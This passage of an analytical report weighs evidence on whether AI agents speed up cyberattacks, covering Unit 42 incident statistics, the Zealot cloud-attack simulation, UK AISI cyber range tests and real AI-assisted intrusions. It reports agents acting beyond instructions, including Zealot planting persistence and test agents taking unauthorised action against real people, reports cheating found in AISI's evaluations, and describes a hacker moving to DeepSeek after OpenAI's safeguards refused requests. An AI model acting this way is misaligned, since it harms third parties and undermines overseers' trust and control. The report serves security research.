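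Hutchins accepts that attackers are getting faster but sees little evidence that generative AI is the reason. The security company CrowdStrike tracks how long intruders take to get from their first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. The average time had been falling since before ChatGPT and reached 29 minutes in 2025. In the fastest case, data theft began within four minutes. Hutchins also argues that an ordinary script could automate most of the steps from a first foothold to control of a network, and that criminals have not written one because they already succeed by hand.

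The falling average is the stronger argument, and it matches what IBM found in its own cases from 2019 to 2021. The point about scripts is less reassuring than Hutchins makes it sound. If criminals haven't automated this part of an attack only because of the effort involved, an AI agent that does the work for them could speed them up considerably.

MalwareTech recommends limiting what an intruder can reach and setting security software to isolate a compromised machine immediately, which most such software can do without generative AI. A fast attack is therefore a reason to automate the response, but not necessarily to buy an AI product.

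Hutchins also looked for reliable comparisons between the speed of AI-powered and human attacks, but found only a few marketing articles from AI companies that did not show their methods. Unit 42 has since offered a comparison from a real intrusion. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* reports that an attacker's AI agents did work that Unit 42 estimated at two weeks of human effort.

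## What real incidents and later tests showed in 2026

In February 2026, a year after it announced the 25-minute simulation, Unit 42 published a report on more than 750 real incidents that it had handled between October 2024 and September 2025. Unit 42 restated the simulation result in the report and wrote that "real-world IR [incident response] data reflects this acceleration".

### Faster thefts and an unchanged median

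| Time to exfiltration | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of the fastest quarter | 285 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Share under one hour | 19% | 22% |
| Median | about two days | two days |

These figures can all be true. If each year had 100 thefts, ranked from fastest to slowest, 19 of the 2024 thefts would have taken less than an hour and the 25th would have taken 285 minutes. In 2025, 22 would have taken less than an hour and the 25th would have taken 72 minutes. The number that took 72 minutes or less would therefore have risen from at least 19 to 25. This increase of at most six thefts reduced the time limit for the fastest quarter by three-quarters because few thefts in 2024 took between one and five hours. The thefts in the middle of the ranking were no faster, so the median did not change.

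The rise from 19% to 22% may be due to chance. Unit 42 did not publish how many thefts it timed, but even if it timed one in every incident (about 500 in the earlier report and 750 in the later one), chance could easily produce a difference of three percentage points. The firm also reports speeds by calendar year, but its cases end in September 2025, so the 2025 figures cover only nine months unless it added later incidents.

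The company's publicity left out the median. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), the post that announced the findings, has "Attacks Now 4x Faster" in its headline and presents the 72 minutes as evidence that AI is compressing attacks. Cybersecurity Dive then reported that attackers were moving "on average four times faster", which is wrong because the typical theft took as long as before. Palo Alto Networks' *The Briefing Behind the 2026 Global IR Report* claims that defenders once had days to respond and then hours, but "now, the data says we have minutes", which was true of only about one theft in five.

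### Whether AI was the cause

Unit 42 did not compare incidents where attackers used AI with those where they did not, so its figures cannot show that AI made thefts faster. Such a comparison would be difficult because much of the relevant activity happens on the attackers' own computers, where investigators can't see it. The firm also gave a mixed account of how common AI had become, writing that attackers had moved to "routine operational use" in 2025 but were "still early in their adoption".

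Unit 42's evidence of AI use comes from individual cases. In one ransomware investigation, it recovered scripts the attackers had used to spread through hundreds of systems. The scripts had unusually thorough comments and many near-identical variants, which is consistent with AI but also with a careful programmer. In an extortion case, the criminals' replies were so even in tone and timing that the negotiators suspected AI. Another criminal stole data without a plan for extorting the victim, had an AI model write one, and then read the threats aloud on video while visibly drunk. An insider used their employer's AI assistant to study the company's systems and write a script to disrupt them.

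Little of this could have shortened the time to exfiltration. The negotiation and the video came after the thefts, and the insider wanted to disrupt systems. The ransomware scripts might have helped attackers reach data sooner, but Unit 42 gives no timing for that case.

A change in where attackers stole data could also explain the faster quarter. Data from online business applications was relevant to 23% of cases in 2025, up from 18% in 2024. In one case, attackers used valid access tokens from a sales tool to reach customer records in Salesforce. As in the MOVEit thefts of 2023, they had no internal network to cross. A few more thefts of this kind in every hundred cases would produce the 72-minute figure even without AI.

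### Preventable gaps

Unit 42 found that preventable gaps had materially contributed to more than 90% of the incidents. Some organisations had installed security software in one business unit but not in another. Others had old accounts that still held permissions nobody needed. The firm examined more than 680,000 cloud identities, which include software accounts and people's accounts, and found that 99% had excessive permissions.

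This finding counts against the idea that only AI can defend against AI. Removing an unused administrator account hinders human and AI intruders alike. Unit 42 concluded that "security is solvable", though it also recommended AI agents to security teams as "the ultimate defense accelerator".

However, the 90% figure is weaker than it sounds. Closing a gap that contributed to a break-in would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. If almost every large organisation has such gaps, investigators will find them after almost every attack. Closing them also takes time, so automatic containment is still worthwhile, with or without generative AI.

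### What other firms time

Other security firms publish much shorter times than Unit 42's two-day median, largely because they time different parts of an attack. The table adds the CrowdStrike and Mandiant figures that Hutchins and FIR Risk cited.

| Firm | Timing starts | Timing stops | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Initial compromise | Confirmed data theft | Median of two days |
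| CrowdStrike | First foothold | Move to another machine or to higher privileges | Average of 29 minutes |
| Mandiant | Initial access | Hand-off to another criminal group | Median of 22 seconds |

The CrowdStrike and Unit 42 figures are compatible, because an intruder can reach a second machine within half an hour but steal nothing until two days later. The quicker hand-offs that Mandiant measured could shorten Unit 42's time to exfiltration even if attackers work no faster. None of the three figures separates AI-assisted attacks from the rest.

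### The Zealot test

In April 2026 Unit 42 published a second simulation, in far more detail than the first. Its researchers built a system of AI agents called Zealot to test whether AI could carry out a complete attack on a cloud environment. A supervisor agent tracked the operation and gave instructions to three specialist agents. One mapped networks, another looked for flaws in web applications, and the third used stolen credentials to reach cloud services and data. The researchers had found that agents without a supervisor duplicated or obstructed one another's work.

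Unit 42's researchers planted flaws in an isolated Google Cloud environment and started Zealot on a machine inside it. They told Zealot to steal sensitive data from a database, without explaining how, and later published the exact instruction. Zealot found a connected network, exploited a flaw in an application there and obtained a credential. The credential did not let it read the database directly, so it exported the data to new storage and gave itself permission to read the copy.

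Zealot went from initial access to data theft in two to three minutes, according to daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*, a summary of press coverage. Unit 42's own walk-through of the attack gives no duration, so it is unclear whether this was a typical run or the fastest, and exactly when the timing began.

The researchers wanted Zealot to work alone, but they sometimes had to step in. The network-mapping agent would spend a long time examining an address that a person could immediately see was irrelevant, and agents also got stuck in loops. Unit 42 does not say whether anyone intervened in the run that took two to three minutes. Zealot also did things nobody had asked for, and in one run it planted a way to keep its access to a machine.

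For Zealot, Unit 42 disclosed the platform, the planted flaws, the instruction, the system's design and the kind of help it needed, none of which it had disclosed for the 2025 simulation. But it again withheld the models' names, and it gave no number of runs or success rate. Other researchers can't reproduce the result without knowing which models to use, although Unit 42 described Zealot as a "transparent, reproducible framework". Unit 42 also described no security team or working defences that might have stopped the attack.

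Zealot took about a tenth of the earlier 25 minutes, but this does not mean that AI attacks became ten times faster in a year. Zealot started inside an environment where its makers had placed a usable route to the data, and nobody outside Unit 42 knows how hard the 2025 target was. The Zealot test is better evidence that AI agents can link several stages of an attack by themselves than of how quickly they would steal data from a real company.

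### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which publishes the design of its tests and how often the models fail, provides stronger evidence of what AI can do. AISI has built two cyber ranges, simulated networks that AI models can attack safely. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, while "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system and takes seven.

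*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the oldest model completed an average of 1.7 steps on the corporate network and the newest completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by as much as 59%, and an attacker needs no special skill to buy more tokens. The best single run reached step 22.

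In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By May, a newer version had succeeded in six of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this newer version also completed the industrial range in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in three of ten.

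AISI also tests models on shorter hacking tasks, measuring each task's length by the time a human expert would need. In February it estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. Other models have since overtaken both, and by the autumn AISI was studying Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

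These tests show that AI can carry out a long intrusion without human help, but not how quickly, because AISI reported steps and success rates rather than elapsed time. AISI also only estimated how long human experts would need for the corporate range, giving 14 hours in the comparison of seven models and 20 hours in April.

The ranges are also easier than most real networks. Models start with access to the network, nobody tries to stop them, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI announced in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason not to rely on the exact success rates.

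AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in July, disclosed that agents with open internet access had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a test. The report explained that AISI tests models with some of their safety filters switched off, whereas criminals who use a commercial model have to get around its filters. Criminals can avoid a provider's controls by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In July, AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI (2026) cautioned that it is uncertain whether open-weight models will catch up with Mythos Preview as quickly.

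### The DeepSeek campaign

Two cases that Unit 42 published in 2026 show how well AI agents performed against real targets. On 30 July it described a Chinese-speaking hacker who used the Chinese AI model DeepSeek through Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model run commands and use software tools. The hacker sent the agent instructions over Telegram. While carrying out one instruction, the agent accidentally exposed the hacker's files to the internet, which allowed Unit 42 to study the operation closely.

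The files included a record of a session on 7 May. The agent picked a known flaw in a program for building AI applications, found 84 installations and identified one that looked vulnerable. The attack failed because that installation lacked a setting the attack needed. The agent gave up on the program, compared ten product families and chose a much more widely used one. It probed about 40 of the 25,209 installations it had found in China. Three of those ran a vulnerable version, but the attack needed a web form that worked without a login, and the agent found none.

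The hacker had more success with manual attacks than with autonomous ones. Unit 42 confirmed that the manual attacks took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The autonomous attacks did not fully compromise any target. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* reports three confirmed successes among more than 460 targets but does not mention that the hacker achieved them manually, so readers could easily credit the AI.

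Unit 42 argued, plausibly, that the agent had only narrowly failed and would have broken into targets with weaker settings. It also estimated that the agent had done hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. But all of that work came before initial access, so it would not have shortened the time to exfiltration. Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat research, told IT Brew that most of the AI attacks it was seeing were "not very successful".

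The hacker had also tried Western models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed belonged to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the hacker towards DeepSeek.

### The ten-hour intrusion

The September case is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up a real attack. A criminal entered a company's network through a service exposed to the internet and had AI agents do most of the remaining work. The operation took less than 10 hours. The agents mapped the company's internal systems, searched its code for passwords and obtained administrator credentials and keys to its cloud accounts. The attacker then continued the operation using the company's own AI services, so the victim paid for the computing. One agent wrote an 80-page report on the weaknesses it had exploited.

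Unit 42 called the breach autonomous, but its diagram of the attack shows the human attacker setting objectives and making the "consequential decisions". eSecurity Planet quoted Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research describing the breach as "a human-directed intrusion" in which AI handled delegated work. CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* reported that Sherrod DeGrippo, Unit 42's vice president of threat intelligence, thought fully agentic attacks were still to come, though "not far" off.

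Some of Unit 42's information about the tools comes from the attacker, who claimed during ransom negotiations to have used frontier AI models and agent software built for attacks. The attacker had a reason to exaggerate while demanding money, but Unit 42 also found traces of several AI models working in parallel, files that agents used to pass notes to each other, and scripts that it was highly confident AI had written. The use of AI is therefore well supported, though it is less certain how much the attacker did personally.

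Unit 42 has not explained how it estimated the time humans would need for the same work. In its written account, it put the time at around two weeks for a coordinated effort by several red teams. Sam Rubin, who leads the unit, told CyberScoop it would take at least 10 days, while Cybersecurity Dive reported two weeks from the same briefing. Two weeks of round-the-clock work would be about 34 times as long as 10 hours, but ten eight-hour days would be only eight times as long.

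Press reports also disagree about what the number 50 refers to. Unit 42 counted more than 50 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that attackers use. Cybersecurity Dive described these as 50 "vulnerabilities and attack paths", and CyberScoop as 50 "applications and other weaknesses". Unit 42's account is the most reliable because Unit 42 investigated the case. It is also the least alarming, since using a stolen password counts as a technique but does not require a software flaw.

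Ten hours is about a fifth of the two-day median for real thefts, but more than eight times the 72 minutes within which the fastest quarter happened. Neither comparison is exact, because the 10 hours cover the whole operation and Unit 42 has not published when the first theft took place. The attacker also spent some of that time setting up several ways back into the network. It tried to plant more of them in the code that configures the company's cloud, but failed because the company had protected that code against unapproved changes, an ordinary safeguard that does not depend on AI.

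In October Unit 42 described an AI-powered espionage campaign against government servers and a criminal who had used AI to plan and carry out several kinds of crime. On 12 November it reported that attackers had used Cairn, an open-source framework for AI agents, to breach semiconductor, defence and civil society targets autonomously. If people played as small a part as that description implies, Cairn did what the DeepSeek agent had failed to do in May.
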